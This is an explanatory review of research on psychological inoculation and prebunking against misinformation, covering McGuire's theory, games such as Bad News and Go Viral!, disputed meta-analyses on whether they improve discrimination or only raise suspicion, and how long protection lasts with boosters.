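Researchers first extended inoculation from truisms to contested subjects such as elections and climate change. This assumes that a weak objection still helps when people have already heard strong ones. McGuire doubted that his results would carry over. He expected that people who know their belief is controversial would welcome supportive arguments and might avoid refutations, because refutations remind them of the case against it. His students had to read authoritative-sounding essays, and he warned against assuming that the results would apply to other kinds of attack, such as arguments from friends. A chatbot that replies to the reader also differs greatly from those essays.

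Researchers next extended inoculation to people who already hold the opposing view. McGuire's method was preventive, but Sander van der Linden, a Cambridge psychologist and the theory's best-known modern proponent, argues that inoculation can also be "therapeutic", since real audiences include people at every stage of "infection". In a 2007 experiment, Michelle Wood gave supporters of agricultural biotechnology, opponents and people with no firm view the same message answering concerns about its risks. All three groups became more resistant to later attacks on the technology.

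"Resistance" doesn't describe the effect on opponents well, though. They were reading an argument against what they believed, and if it worked, it changed their minds. McGuire's experiments didn't test this, because nearly everyone in them began by agreeing with the belief being defended. If inoculation includes changing opponents' minds, it is hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion, and whoever writes the message decides which side's beliefs need correcting.

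The largest change was from issue-based to technique-based inoculation. Issue-based messages take a lot of work because somebody has to write a new one for every claim. A lesson about a technique could in principle cover thousands of claims, including ones that nobody has invented yet. CREST's *A psychological vaccine against misinformation*, written by researchers who made such lessons, describes short videos that warn viewers of possible manipulation and then give them a "microdose" of weakened examples. The video about false dichotomies uses a scene from *Star Wars*.

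A viewer has no belief about *Star Wars* that she needs to defend, so the threat must be that someone might fool her, and the refutation can only show what is wrong with a form of argument. This approach assumes that the lesson carries over from films to politics, and that a technique stops working on people who spot it. McGuire tested neither assumption, since all his defensive messages dealt with the belief he was about to attack. The Institute had relied on the second assumption when it taught the seven devices, and the early experiments gave it little support.

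Proponents see technique lessons as a natural development of inoculation theory, and Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2026) include them among its applications in *Inoculation Against Misinformation*. Fransen and colleagues disagree, arguing that McGuire's treatment strengthens a belief by making people think about the arguments for it, while technique lessons work by a different process, helping people recognise manipulation. They add that a message can still influence someone who knows it is misleading. Technique lessons may still work, but because of this difference, the success of McGuire's essays is weak evidence for the games and videos that came later.

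### The pooled results and the missing role of threat

In 2010 the communication researchers Banas and Rains published a meta-analysis of 54 tests of inoculation. On average, inoculation increased resistance to persuasion by about 0.43 standard deviations compared with no treatment and 0.22 compared with supportive messages (converted from the unit Fransen and colleagues use). An effect of 0.43 means that the average inoculated person resists an attack better than about two thirds of untreated people. The meta-analysis left out McGuire's own studies because he had reported too few statistics.

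Refutational-same and refutational-different messages protected people equally well, so the complete failure against new objections in 1961 looks unusual. This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of technique-based inoculation, but the "different" refutations in these studies usually concerned the same issue. Even if answering one argument against biotechnology helps people resist another, it may not help them resist an argument about immigration.

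The timing of protection didn't match McGuire's prediction either. He expected protection to grow for a while and then fade, but Banas and Rains found that it was equally strong immediately and after a moderate delay, then declined after about two weeks. That decline is one reason later researchers became interested in boosters.

They also found no significant increase in resistance with greater threat. This is a problem for the theory, because threat is supposed to prompt people to counterargue. A later experiment by Banas and colleagues poses a similar problem. Its messages made people more resistant to anti-vaccine conspiracy theories without raising "motivational threat", the desire to defend one's belief, according to *Re-examining the effect of inoculation messages on anti-vaccine conspiracy attitudes*, which describes an attempt to replicate the experiment.

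Perhaps threat matters but researchers measured it badly. Older questionnaires tended to ask whether people felt afraid or at risk, but someone can want to defend a belief without feeling afraid. A little threat may also be enough to start the process. If nearly every inoculation message supplies that much, comparing messages with more and less threat will show no effect. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't prove that threat is useless.

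The simplest alternative is that inoculation gives people information. They hear the answer to an objection, remember it, and find the objection less convincing later. But this doesn't easily explain why refuting one objection protects people against another. Something more general seems to carry over, but the average effects can't show whether it is motivation, a lower opinion of the other side's arguments, or suspicion of anyone who attacks the belief.

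There is decent evidence that inoculation against a particular set of arguments works, but the explanation of why it works is still mostly conjecture. A designer who adds an alarming warning because "threat activates the immune response" is relying on that conjecture.

### Warnings without refutations

Some forewarnings reveal only that somebody intends to persuade people. Others name the topic and the side the speaker will take, which lets people prepare arguments. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) describes Benoit's earlier synthesis of 12 studies, in which messages were less persuasive to people who had been warned. But Wood and Quinn also show that reviewers had disagreed about how consistent the effects are, and that a warning about topic and stance can make people either more susceptible or more resistant. For instance, someone who expects to hear a strong case may soften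 her position in advance to avoid looking gullible.

The persuasion knowledge model, which the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994, explains how recognising intent could be enough by itself. People gradually learn what advertisers and salespeople want and which tactics they use. When a shopper trying on a coat recognises a compliment as a sales tactic, the compliment means something different to her, and she can discount it without refuting anything. She may also decide that she wants the coat anyway, since the model describes how people cope with persuasion in general, which includes more than resisting it.

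McGuire's experiment suggests that recognising intent isn't always necessary. He disguised the whole session as a reading test, and the refutations still protected the students. But the refutations mentioned "misguided attacks" on the belief, so they contained a hint of a warning.

The two approaches also have different weaknesses. A refutation helps little if the persuader picks a subject nobody prepared for. A warning about intent works for any subject, but people have to apply it to the right speaker at the right moment, and it doesn't help them judge whether the speaker is correct. Most warnings about persuasive chatbots are warnings about intent.

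### Is misinformation like a virus?

McGuire used the medical analogy to describe people who had no practice defending a belief. His modern successors also apply it to the messages, which they describe as a virus that spreads from person to person. Van der Linden told The Psychologist that if misinformation behaves like a virus, "then we can also create a vaccine".

Williams objects that people don't catch false beliefs passively, as they would a virus. Most people see little outright false news, and the small minority who see a lot of it often seek it out because it supports what they already want to believe. He also thinks people are usually too stubborn rather than too gullible. The 21 soldiers who went to China were only about half a percent of the American prisoners, and many of them probably feared a court martial at home. If stubbornness is the main problem, lessons in vigilance could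 give people new excuses for ignoring reliable sources.

McGuire found that one short essay considerably weakened beliefs that students had held almost without question. Yet even the undefended students finished at 9.94, still on the believing side of the scale's midpoint of 8. McGuire had also chosen truisms because he expected them to be easy to weaken.

The proponents' reply is mostly about how misinformation spreads. In *Comparing misinformation to a virus is both accurate and useful*, van der Linden answers a similar critique by other psychologists. He points out that standard epidemiological models, which divide a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people, fit data from social networks well. On most platforms the average "infected" user passes a falsehood on to more than one other person, so it can spread widely. He accepts that the analogy isn't perfect, but it doesn't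 require everyone to be gullible, because the models can also allow for people who are nearly immune or who need repeated exposure.

*The virus metaphor for misinformation is flawed*, a critical reply to him by Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, accepts that the models are useful for describing spread. But it points out that the same models also describe the growth of church membership and the popularity of songs, so fitting them to something doesn't show that a vaccine against it exists. This is correct. A model can include a group of people whom a prebunk has made resistant, but only an experiment can show how large that group should be.

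Compton and van der Linden make the more modest claim that keeping the analogy in mind helps researchers develop the theory and write better messages. McGuire did get useful predictions from it, including the surprising one that supportive arguments alone would protect people poorly.

Technique-based inoculation also depends on misinformation having features that people can learn to recognise on any subject. Van der Linden lists six: discrediting opponents, emotional language, polarisation, impersonation, conspiracy theories and trolling. Williams objects that reliable sources use such techniques too, which fits what Bruns and colleagues found in climate coverage. Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech is highly emotional, and some conspiracies, such as the Catholic Church's concealment of child abuse, really happened.

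Although this rules out a reliable test for falsehood, a technique can still be a useful clue if it is more common in false stories than in true ones. Whether learning to recognize it helps a reader depends on how large that difference is in the news she sees, and on whether she treats the technique as a reason to check the story or to reject it.

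## Do prebunking games and videos improve judgement or only raise suspicion?

Bad News is a free browser game in which the player tries to build an audience for fake news. She chooses which false stories to post and watches two meters, one for followers and one for credibility. If her credibility drops to zero, she loses. To win, she has to use all six manipulation techniques on van der Linden's list, from impersonation to trolling, and earns a badge for each. The game rewards players who manipulate their audience and nudges reluctant players to do the same, as Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) explain in *Re-examining the bad news game*.

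Bad News takes about 15 minutes to play, and Go Viral!, a similar game about Covid-19, takes about five. Go Viral! players collect likes and learn three techniques: fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories. People have played Bad News more than a million times, and the UK Cabinet Office, the World Health Organization and the United Nations have backed Go Viral!. Both games are technique-based inoculation. Their designers hope that people who have used a trick themselves will notice when others use it on them.

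Jon Roozenbeek and van der Linden, who created Bad News, published the first evaluation of the game in 2019. They invited players to rate the reliability of five posts from 1 to 7 before and after playing, and more than 14,000 did so. The researchers had made up three of the posts, and the other two were true. Ratings of the false posts fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while ratings of the true ones hardly changed. But the study had no comparison group, and the players had volunteered.

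A 2020 experiment led by Melisa Basol fixed both problems by randomly assigning 198 people to play Bad News or Tetris. Participants rated 18 false posts and three true ones. The Bad News players' ratings of the false posts fell more than the Tetris players' did. The researchers concluded that the game made people better at spotting misinformation, but their article didn't mention the true posts.

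### The first reanalysis

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham went back to the raw data from five papers on the two games and included the true items. They measured discrimination by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that someone rates a random true item as more reliable than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Their measure of response bias runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means more suspicion of all items. These are some of their results:

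| What people played | People | AUC before → after | Suspicion before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News (2019 survey) | 13,564 | 0.88 → 0.91 | −0.09 → 0.04 |
| Bad News (2020 experiment) | 96 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.24 |
| Tetris (2020 experiment) | 102 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Bad News, harder posts | 480 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.21 → 0.36 |
| Bad News, easier posts | 480 | 0.83 → 0.84 | 0.14 → 0.17 |
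| Go Viral! (in-game survey) | 1,771 | 0.89 → 0.90 | 0.03 → 0.13 |

Suspicion rose in most of the studies, while discrimination barely changed. The 2019 survey did show a small but clear gain in discrimination, which Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute to its two true posts. One said that President Trump wanted a wall on the Mexican border, and the other that Brexit would happen in 2019. Players had already rated these posts 6.10 out of 7 on average before the game. A game won't make people doubt news they have heard many times, even if it makes them more suspicious, but they can easily become more doubtful of a false post such as the one saying that a pay dispute would delay the next season of *Game of Thrones*. A general rise in suspicion would therefore lower only the ratings of the false posts and look like better judgement.

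In the 2020 experiment, the true posts were about as obscure as the false ones. One true post reported that the Super Bowl's television ratings had hit a ten-year low. This time, Bad News players lowered their ratings of both the true and the false posts.

This is a convincing objection to the 2019 result. But the title of the reanalysis says the games "do not improve discrimination", which its results don't quite show. The paper's summary of results has eight comparisons of people before and after playing one of the games. Average AUC rose in seven and stayed level in one, with a mean gain of about 0.02. It hardly changed in the groups that played Tetris or nothing. Some of the gain comes from the flawed 2019 survey, and some from a later Go Viral! test in which the Tetris players improved too. But it takes roughly 800 players to reliably detect a gain of 0.1 standard deviations, and two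 of the Bad News groups had fewer than 60. The reanalysis rules out a large improvement in judgement, but not a small one.

### Independent tests

Van der Linden co-authored all five papers, so independent results matter. In 2022 four teams of psychology undergraduates at the University of Victoria in Canada each repeated the 2020 experiment with new posts, eight of them true and 24 false. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) combined the results for 353 students. Among those who played Bad News, belief in false posts fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true posts by 0.51.

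The original finding about false posts therefore held up very well in all four teams' results. But the AUC analysis showed no improvement in telling true posts from false ones, and the data were about eight times as likely under "no effect" as under "some effect". In one team's results, belief fell slightly more for false posts than for true ones, though the difference was only just beyond what chance would explain. The teams also asked about truth or accuracy rather than reliability, the term used in the 2020 experiment, so the drop in belief doesn't depend on the word "reliability".

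In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) compared fact-checking, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation with three alternatives of their own, testing 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Every method reduced belief in false information, but also made factual information less credible. This suggests that games aren't the only interventions that reduce belief in factual information. People often cite the paper as independent evidence against inoculation. Stafford, for example, describes it as showing that inoculation made participants more sceptical without improving their discrimination. But inoculation wasn't among the established methods tested, so the results are little evidence of how well the games work, and a fall in belief in both kinds of item doesn't by itself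 show that discrimination stayed the same.

### Four syntheses with different answers

The proponents replied with a much larger analysis. Simchon and colleagues, who include van der Linden, applied signal detection theory to 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants. Their statistical model pools the experiments but lets the effect differ from one to the next. They found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination between reliable and unreliable news without increasing response bias. If they are right, the games and videos don't make people more suspicious of news in general.

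*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reaches the opposite conclusion. It is a network meta-analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, a method that compares many treatments at once through the control groups they share. Inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to call items false but no better at telling true from false. Paying people for correct answers improved this ability without making them more suspicious. This suggests that some mistakes on headline tests come from a lack of effort, which a lesson in technique may do little to change.

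An earlier synthesis supports the proponents more. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used average ratings instead of signal detection measures. In its corrected figures, inoculation lowered credibility ratings for misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised those for true information by 0.20.

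| Synthesis | What it covers | Telling true from false | Suspicion of true items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | Five papers on two games | No gain when items were comparable | Higher |
| Lu and colleagues | 42 inoculation studies, 42,530 people | Discernment up by 0.20 (12 studies) | Lower |
| Simchon and colleagues | 33 inoculation experiments, 37,025 people | Better | No general increase |
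| Network meta-analysis | 30 experiments on many methods, 30,530 people | No gain from inoculation | Higher |

### Why they disagree

The simplest reason is that they pooled different studies. Lu and colleagues included issue-based messages, which often teach facts. A message explaining how strongly scientists agree about climate change should make true statements about the climate more believable, and Lu's team found their strongest effect on true information in climate studies. A game about trolling doesn't teach such facts. Seabrooke and colleagues point out that in the studies covered by both Lu's team and the 2023 reanalysis, Lu's team also found that inoculation mostly lowered ratings of true news.

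According to Stafford, all 33 experiments in the proponents' analysis came from their own extended research group. He praises the analysis for its open data and preregistration, and it moved him towards thinking that inoculation works. But he worries that the experiments may share a flaw, such as using false items with clear but unrealistic signs of being false, which would make 33 experiments not much better than one. He stresses that he doesn't know of one.

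The network meta-analysis has a different weakness, because its total of 30,530 people makes the evidence on inoculation look much larger than it is. According to its supplement, only 729 of the 19,260 people in the main analysis received inoculation. In the extended analysis of all 30,530, 2,711 people received inoculation alone and 1,466 received it with feedback. Only 57 people received feedback alone, so the finding that it had no significant effect means very little.

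The analysts also had to turn rating scales into true-or-false answers. They treated answers at the exact midpoint as missing and excluded participants with missing answers. Overall, they lost about 28% of participants. The analysis would therefore exclude someone who moved from "probably reliable" to "not sure" about a false headline after playing a game, even though that change is a modest success.

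The syntheses may also be measuring different skills. Researchers often write the false items so that each one displays a technique from the game, and take the true items from ordinary news. If only the false items contain emotional language, a player who has learned to distrust emotional language will improve her score, and a signal detection analysis will correctly show better discrimination. But she has learned to separate manipulative posts from neutral ones, and would do worse on a test with emotional true stories and dry false ones. A proponent can reasonably reply that the games teach people to spot manipulation. In that case, people should describe the result as better recognition of techniques rather than a better sense of what is true.

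The strongest result in favour of Bad News comes from a 2023 study of 1,002 people in India, led by Ananya Iyengar, in which discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations. Everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants and reversed the order for about half of them. Average discrimination, measured by AUC, went from 0.73 to 0.72. But even the people who saw the headlines in the original order didn't improve, though they should have if the second set was easier. Nobody has explained why the first study found an improvement. With only two true headlines in each set, chance differences between samples could be large.

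Critics can also be too quick to dismiss a positive result. Seabrooke and colleagues describe a study of 516 Swedish pupils whose average AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after they played Bad News, and call the effect negligible at 0.06 standard deviations. That figure looks wrong, because AUC scores in the studies above typically have a standard deviation of about 0.2. A rise of 0.04 would then be about 0.2 standard deviations, which is small but perhaps worthwhile for a short game. However, the Swedish study had no control group and used the same items before and after the game.

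*Combating misinformation*, a "megastudy" with 33,233 American participants, avoided the differences between studies by testing nine methods in the same setting, using true, false and misleading headlines about health and politics. A wide variety of the methods improved discernment, both when people judged accuracy and when they decided what to share. This is good news for the field, and including misleading headlines makes the test more realistic. But the study doesn't settle the argument about inoculation, because when discernment is measured by average ratings, part of an improvement can come from a change in response bias.

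In *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, a presentation of their unfinished reanalysis, Pfänder and Altay (2025) said it wasn't yet clear whether such interventions sharpen judgement or only make people more sceptical. Their work is a useful check because they have no stake in inoculation. But the first 13 experiments in their data tested interventions such as warning labels and literacy tips, and none tested an inoculation game.

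The evidence suggests that Bad News often makes people more suspicious of unfamiliar items and improves their discrimination by between zero and about 0.2 standard deviations. The higher estimates come mainly from studies by the game's supporters. The case for videos is harder to judge because the critics' reanalysis covered only games.

### Does a technique mark a falsehood?

A persuasion technique is a useful clue only if it is more common in false stories than in true ones. There is also little reason to warn people about a technique that does no harm. The European climate study described earlier, *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, casts doubt on whether these techniques do harm, since adding them to statements mostly made people agree less, especially when the statements were true.

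The effects differed by technique, however. Appeals to authority and the black-and-white fallacy (presenting only two options) raised agreement with false statements relative to true ones. Name-calling and thought-terminating clichés (stock phrases that shut down discussion) lowered agreement with both true and false statements. People already seem to dislike name-calling without a lesson, so a game that teaches them to distrust it even more will prevent little harm and make them reject more true statements that contain it. A lesson about false authorities or false choices looks more useful, at least for climate claims. The techniques also had more effect on people with extreme views on climate change, which the researchers hadn't expected.

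This experiment measured whether techniques persuade people, not how often they appear in false stories. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, used a language model to label the techniques in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. Most of the claims were false or misleading. Emotional appeals and appeals to authority each appeared in about 65% of them.

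Whether that is a strong warning sign depends on how often true news does the same, which this collection can't show. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 stories are false, and that 40% of true stories also contain an emotional appeal. About 33 of the false stories and 380 of the true ones would then contain one. A reader who noticed the appeal could raise her estimate that the story is false from 5% to about 8%, which is a reason to look a bit more closely but a poor reason to reject the story.

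Rarer techniques, or combinations of them, may be better clues. Guo and colleagues found that conspiracy theories, fabricated information and appeals to fear tend to occur together across languages. A story with all three might be much more suspect than one with a single emotional phrase, but researchers would need to test this on true stories too.

### The cost of extra suspicion

When the University of Zurich announced the study by Hoes and colleagues, it pointed out that reliable news is still much more common than misinformation in many Western democracies. Headline tests usually have a very different mix of the two, so a change in a reader that looks like a success in the test can look like a failure in everyday life.

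The suspicious reader from the earlier example went from flagging 60% of false items and 20% of true ones to flagging 70% and 30%. On a test like the one in the 2020 experiment, with 18 false posts and three true ones, this change would look beneficial because she would catch 1.8 more false posts on average and wrongly reject only 0.3 more true ones. In the earlier feed of 1,000 items, 50 of them false, she would catch five more false items but wrongly flag 95 more true ones. The share of her flagged items that were false would fall from about 14% to about 11%.

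Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If believing one falsehood does more than 19 times as much harm as doubting one true report, the suspicious reader is better off. That could be true of a fake cure that poisons people. But Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that rejecting the truth can be more dangerous than believing a falsehood. Someone who doubts the evidence for Covid vaccines may refuse one, which the two researchers consider worse than believing that 5G masts cause the disease.

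The example overstates the problem in some ways. Its rates are invented, and lowering a rating from 5 to 4 isn't the same as rejecting a story. Much true news also resembles the posts about Brexit and the wall, which people knew too well to doubt. Such obvious items spoiled the 2019 survey as a test of judgement, but they are a fairly realistic part of a news feed. Suspicion has little effect on belief in them and mainly reduces belief in true stories that are new to the reader.

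Inoculation doesn't always make people more suspicious of true statements. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found that an inoculation about accuracy made people slightly better at judging false statements in favour of delaying climate action, by 0.11 standard deviations. It made no meaningful difference to how they judged true statements or false ones that supported climate action, so it protected them against falsehoods from only one side of the debate. This comparison was exploratory and needs repeating.

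### Teaching techniques with less suspicion

Seabrooke and colleagues think Bad News fails to improve discrimination partly because it includes so little about what reliable news looks like. They also note that people who say they are guessing still judge headlines better than chance. This suggests that readers rely on knowledge they can't put into words, and a list of six techniques may add little to it.

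Playing a game and then practising with feedback may work better than playing alone. In experiments led by Johannes Leder, some people did feedback exercises after playing Bad News. In one experiment with 2,558 participants, suspicion rose by 0.35 standard deviations among those who only played the game and by 0.16 among those who also did the exercises. The exercise group also got better at telling real news from misinformation, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. In a later experiment, with 882 people and no control group, that improvement was 0.19 and participants became slightly less suspicious.

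Another approach is to remind people to consider whether a claim is true, as well as whether it uses a manipulation technique. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Gordon Pennycook and others, in which inoculation against emotional manipulation improved discernment only when the researchers combined it with a prompt to consider accuracy.

Guo's team tried something similar with 749 American adults. Some read about 13 groups of persuasion techniques and practised spotting them in three claims, with feedback. One version of the lesson added that a claim can use these techniques and still be true. Everyone then rated seven true claims and 13 false ones. A language model had written all the false ones.

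Average belief in the true claims was almost identical whether people had read the full lesson, part of it or nothing. The full lesson widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. AUC, a secondary measure of how well the ratings separated true claims from false ones, rose from 0.76 to 0.80, which was barely statistically significant. With about 150 people per group, the experiment was too small to settle whether the lesson improved judgement. Reliably detecting an effect of the observed size, 0.15 standard deviations, would take about 700 people per group.

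The lesson seemed to help more with claims on unfamiliar topics, where it widened the gap by 0.42 points, compared with 0.04 for familiar ones. This makes sense, because people who know the facts don't need clues from the wording. But the researchers asked about familiarity after the lesson, which could have influenced the answers. Fewer people also finished the technique lessons than the other conditions (85% against 92%), so those who stayed may have been keener. When participants explained their ratings of false claims, only 4.1% of the explanations after the full lesson named a technique from it, compared with 1.3% among people who had read nothing.

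The added reminder may not be what kept people from becoming cynical, since those who learned the techniques without it didn't lose belief in true claims either. The reminder made a clearer difference when the team gave the same lessons to Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the techniques alone, the model's average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, and its rating of false claims didn't fall. With the reminder added, it rated true claims higher than before and false ones lower.

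## How long does the protection last?

Most of the experiments on games described so far tested people within minutes of playing, but someone might watch a prebunking video in March and not see the kind of message it warned about until May. The older meta-analysis estimated that protection starts to decline after about two weeks, but it didn't compare games and videos with text. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments with 11,759 people in the United States that tested how quickly protection fades, why, and whether a booster restores it.

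### Text, game and video after a month

In the first experiment, some people read a page that combined the scientific consensus on human-caused climate change with an inoculation against misinformation about it, while others sorted words. They read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree, either immediately or about 8 or 29 days later. They then estimated the percentage of climate scientists who have concluded that humans are causing climate change, which is 97%.

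On the first day, the petition lowered the word-sorting group's average estimate of the consensus from 84% to 80%. In the inoculated group, the estimate rose from 85% to 92%. If the lesson had only blocked the petition, the estimate would have stayed at 85%, so some of the effect probably came from reading about the consensus a few minutes earlier. Some of the later fading may therefore be people forgetting the consensus figure.

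The second experiment used Bad News, and participants rated how reliable they found misleading posts. The other three used a video about emotional language, such as calling a "serious accident" a "horrific accident". To test the video, the researchers wrote a manipulative and a neutral version of ten news stories. Each participant saw one version of each story, chosen at random, and rated how manipulative it was. Because both versions cover the same subject, this is a fair test of whether people recognize the technique, but not of whether they can judge what is true.

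The effects below are in standard deviations, compared with people who had no lesson:

| Lesson | People analysed | Same day | After 8–9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate text | 1,825 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Bad News | 674 | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant |
| 30-second video (fifth experiment) | 5,703 at first, 2,220 at the end | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 |

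The text lost about half its effect in the first eight days and much less over the next three weeks. This decline resembles ordinary forgetting and lacks the early growth that McGuire predicted. The researchers had predicted no effect after 29 days. The effect that remained was statistically significant, but in a second analysis the data were only about twice as likely if the effect was real as if it wasn't, which is weak evidence.

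The result for Bad News after nine days is compatible with anything from no effect to an effect of 0.50. An early draft of the paper described some results of this kind as "mixed evidence" for the hypotheses, but the researchers changed the label to "no evidence" or "inconclusive" after a reviewer called it misleading, according to the paper's *Peer Review File*. The game's effect may have disappeared, or the experiment may have been too small to detect what was left, since it ended with about 135 people per group instead of the planned 220. The researchers looked only at ratings of misleading posts, so the part that faded could have been better judgement or general suspicion.

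### How a test can act as a booster

The researchers write in the paper's abstract that videos can remain effective for a month, and in its discussion that the video's effect lost significance within two weeks. Both statements fit their data, although they seem to contradict each other. In the third and fourth experiments, with 7,040 participants in total, each person took the test only once, either on the first day or later. In the fifth, everyone took it on the first day and again about a month later.

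Rating ten posts straight after watching the video makes viewers recall and apply the lesson, which strengthens their memory of it. The comparison group takes the same test but has no lesson to rehearse. The difference between the groups a month later is therefore the combined effect of the lesson and the practice. When the video runs as an advertisement, viewers get no practice, so its effect will probably fade sooner.

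In *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) measured how much an immediate test helps the protection last. In their first experiment, with 503 people, some participants rated posts right after watching an inoculation video and again 48 hours later, while others watched the video but rated posts only after 48 hours. At 48 hours, those who had taken the immediate test were better than the comparison group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones by 0.42 standard deviations, while those who hadn't were better by only 0.01.

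The 503 people were split among at least three groups, so the second figure is imprecise and a small effect could have remained. But a second experiment, with 673 people, found a similar pattern for a game. It also found evidence that the immediate test works by strengthening people's memory of the lesson.

This helps explain why the effect of the Bad News game looked very durable in an earlier study. In *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021) tested 151 people at regular intervals and found that the effect stayed stable for at least three months. When they repeated the experiment with 194 people and no regular tests, the effect was no longer significant after two months. A third experiment suggested that players weren't simply remembering their earlier answers.

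*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* describes inoculation as lasting three months or more if people receive "brief reminders". But in the three-month Bad News experiment, people repeatedly rated headlines. The result may not hold for a campaign whose reminders are slogans, because slogans don't give people practice.

A designer could instead build the practice into the lesson. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) added the exercises described earlier to inoculation games with this kind of decay in mind.

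### Memory or motivation?

Protection could fade because people forget the lesson or because they stop caring about resisting misinformation. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers measured memory with a quiz on the lesson, and motivation by asking people how much they agreed with statements such as that thinking about misinformation "motivates me to resist" it. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much of the lesson's effect each explained. Memory was the stronger predictor in all three formats. In the game experiment, motivation had no significant direct effect on people's ratings, although more motivated people remembered more.

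We can't tell from a model like this whether memory causes resistance, since attentive people probably do better on both the quiz and the posts. The boosters are better evidence because the researchers assigned them at random. After about eight days, some people in the text experiment read the same page again. Some Bad News players played a five-minute version of the game in which they chose three techniques to review. Both boosters clearly improved quiz scores a month after the first lesson, but neither raised motivation.

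The boosters' effect on protection was less clear. On day 29, the effect was 0.48 for people who had read the climate page twice and 0.28 for those who had read it once, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Players who got the short game weren't significantly better protected than people who had never played. Maertens and colleagues still conclude that boosters "consistently helped to restore intervention effects", which overstates the results of these two experiments.

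The fifth experiment tested the parts of the booster separately. Everyone in the table below watched the 30-second inoculation video, then a second video about nine days later. One of the second videos had emotional music and a warning about manipulative content but didn't explain any techniques. Another explained the technique again, without the music or the warning.

| Second video | Technique recognition on day 29, compared with no lesson | Gain in memory, compared with no booster |
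|---|---|---|
| Control video (no booster) | 0.23 | – |
| Warning only | 0.26 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Original video again | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Explanation only | 0.44 | 0.27 |

All four groups recognised manipulation better than people who had never had a lesson. Of the boosters, only the explanation seems to have added much, and the published figures suggest that its advantage over no booster is probably not due to chance. The researchers concluded that memory is the main reason protection lasts, and that motivation helps mostly by making people remember more.

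The table doesn't fit that conclusion perfectly. Seeing the original video again improved memory at least as much as the explanation did, yet those viewers were hardly better at recognising manipulation than people who got no booster. If remembering the lesson were enough, the repeat should have worked too. The explanation may have taught something useful that the quiz didn't cover. It may also just be a better lesson that people saw closer to the test. The experiment can't rule this out because no group saw the explanation alone.

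The evidence that motivation doesn't make protection last longer is weaker still. The warning was supposed to raise motivation but didn't, so the experiment did not test whether more motivated people stay protected for longer. John Banas, a co-author of the older meta-analysis, reviewed the paper and doubted that the warning "was ever going to work", because it gave people nothing to think through. The researchers agreed and added his point to their discussion.

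### The people who dropped out

By the 30-day test, about 48% of participants had dropped out of the text experiment and 47% out of the game experiment. About 60% dropped out of the fifth experiment, which required three sessions. Within each experiment, dropout rates differed by less than ten percentage points between groups, so comparisons between people with and without a lesson are still reasonably fair.

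It's harder to say how much of the video's effect lasted. The researchers estimated that 78% remained without a booster, dividing 0.23 by 0.30. But the 0.30 comes from all 5,703 people who took the first test, and the 0.23 from the 2,220 who completed every session on time. Those who stayed were 53 on average, compared with 46 in the other two video experiments, which recruited through the same company. People who return for three surveys may also pay more attention to an educational video than most people do.

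One reviewer objected to "long-term" in the paper's title, arguing that nobody would call a vaccine effective in the long run if it had only worked for 30 days. The researchers answered that in memory research "long-term" usually means anything longer than a few seconds. They kept the title but added a statement that psychological inoculation generally protects less than a medical vaccine and wears off sooner. The University of Oxford then announced that the boosters can "significantly enhance long-term resistance to misinformation", which the public would probably take to mean resistance that lasts for years.

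### Paying for reminders

Other kinds of protection fade too. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites research in the United States, Great Britain and Canada in which the effects of Covid-19 fact-checks disappeared within weeks. Bruns and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that forewarnings and labels may lose their effect within one to two weeks. Some results are more encouraging. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (2026), for example, found an effect on Instagram after five months. But anyone planning a campaign should assume that a single short lesson will need repeating.

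Protection that fades makes a campaign more expensive, because people need reminders. Suppose it costs 5 cents to show someone a video, and the effect lasts a month. Showing it once to a million people costs $50,000, but keeping them protected for a year costs $600,000, assuming every showing reaches the same million people. If each showing reaches a random 60% of them, only 36% will see both the first lesson and any given reminder, and about 0.2% will see all twelve showings. Total views can't reveal this problem, because twelve views could mean one person saw the video twelve times or twelve people saw it once.

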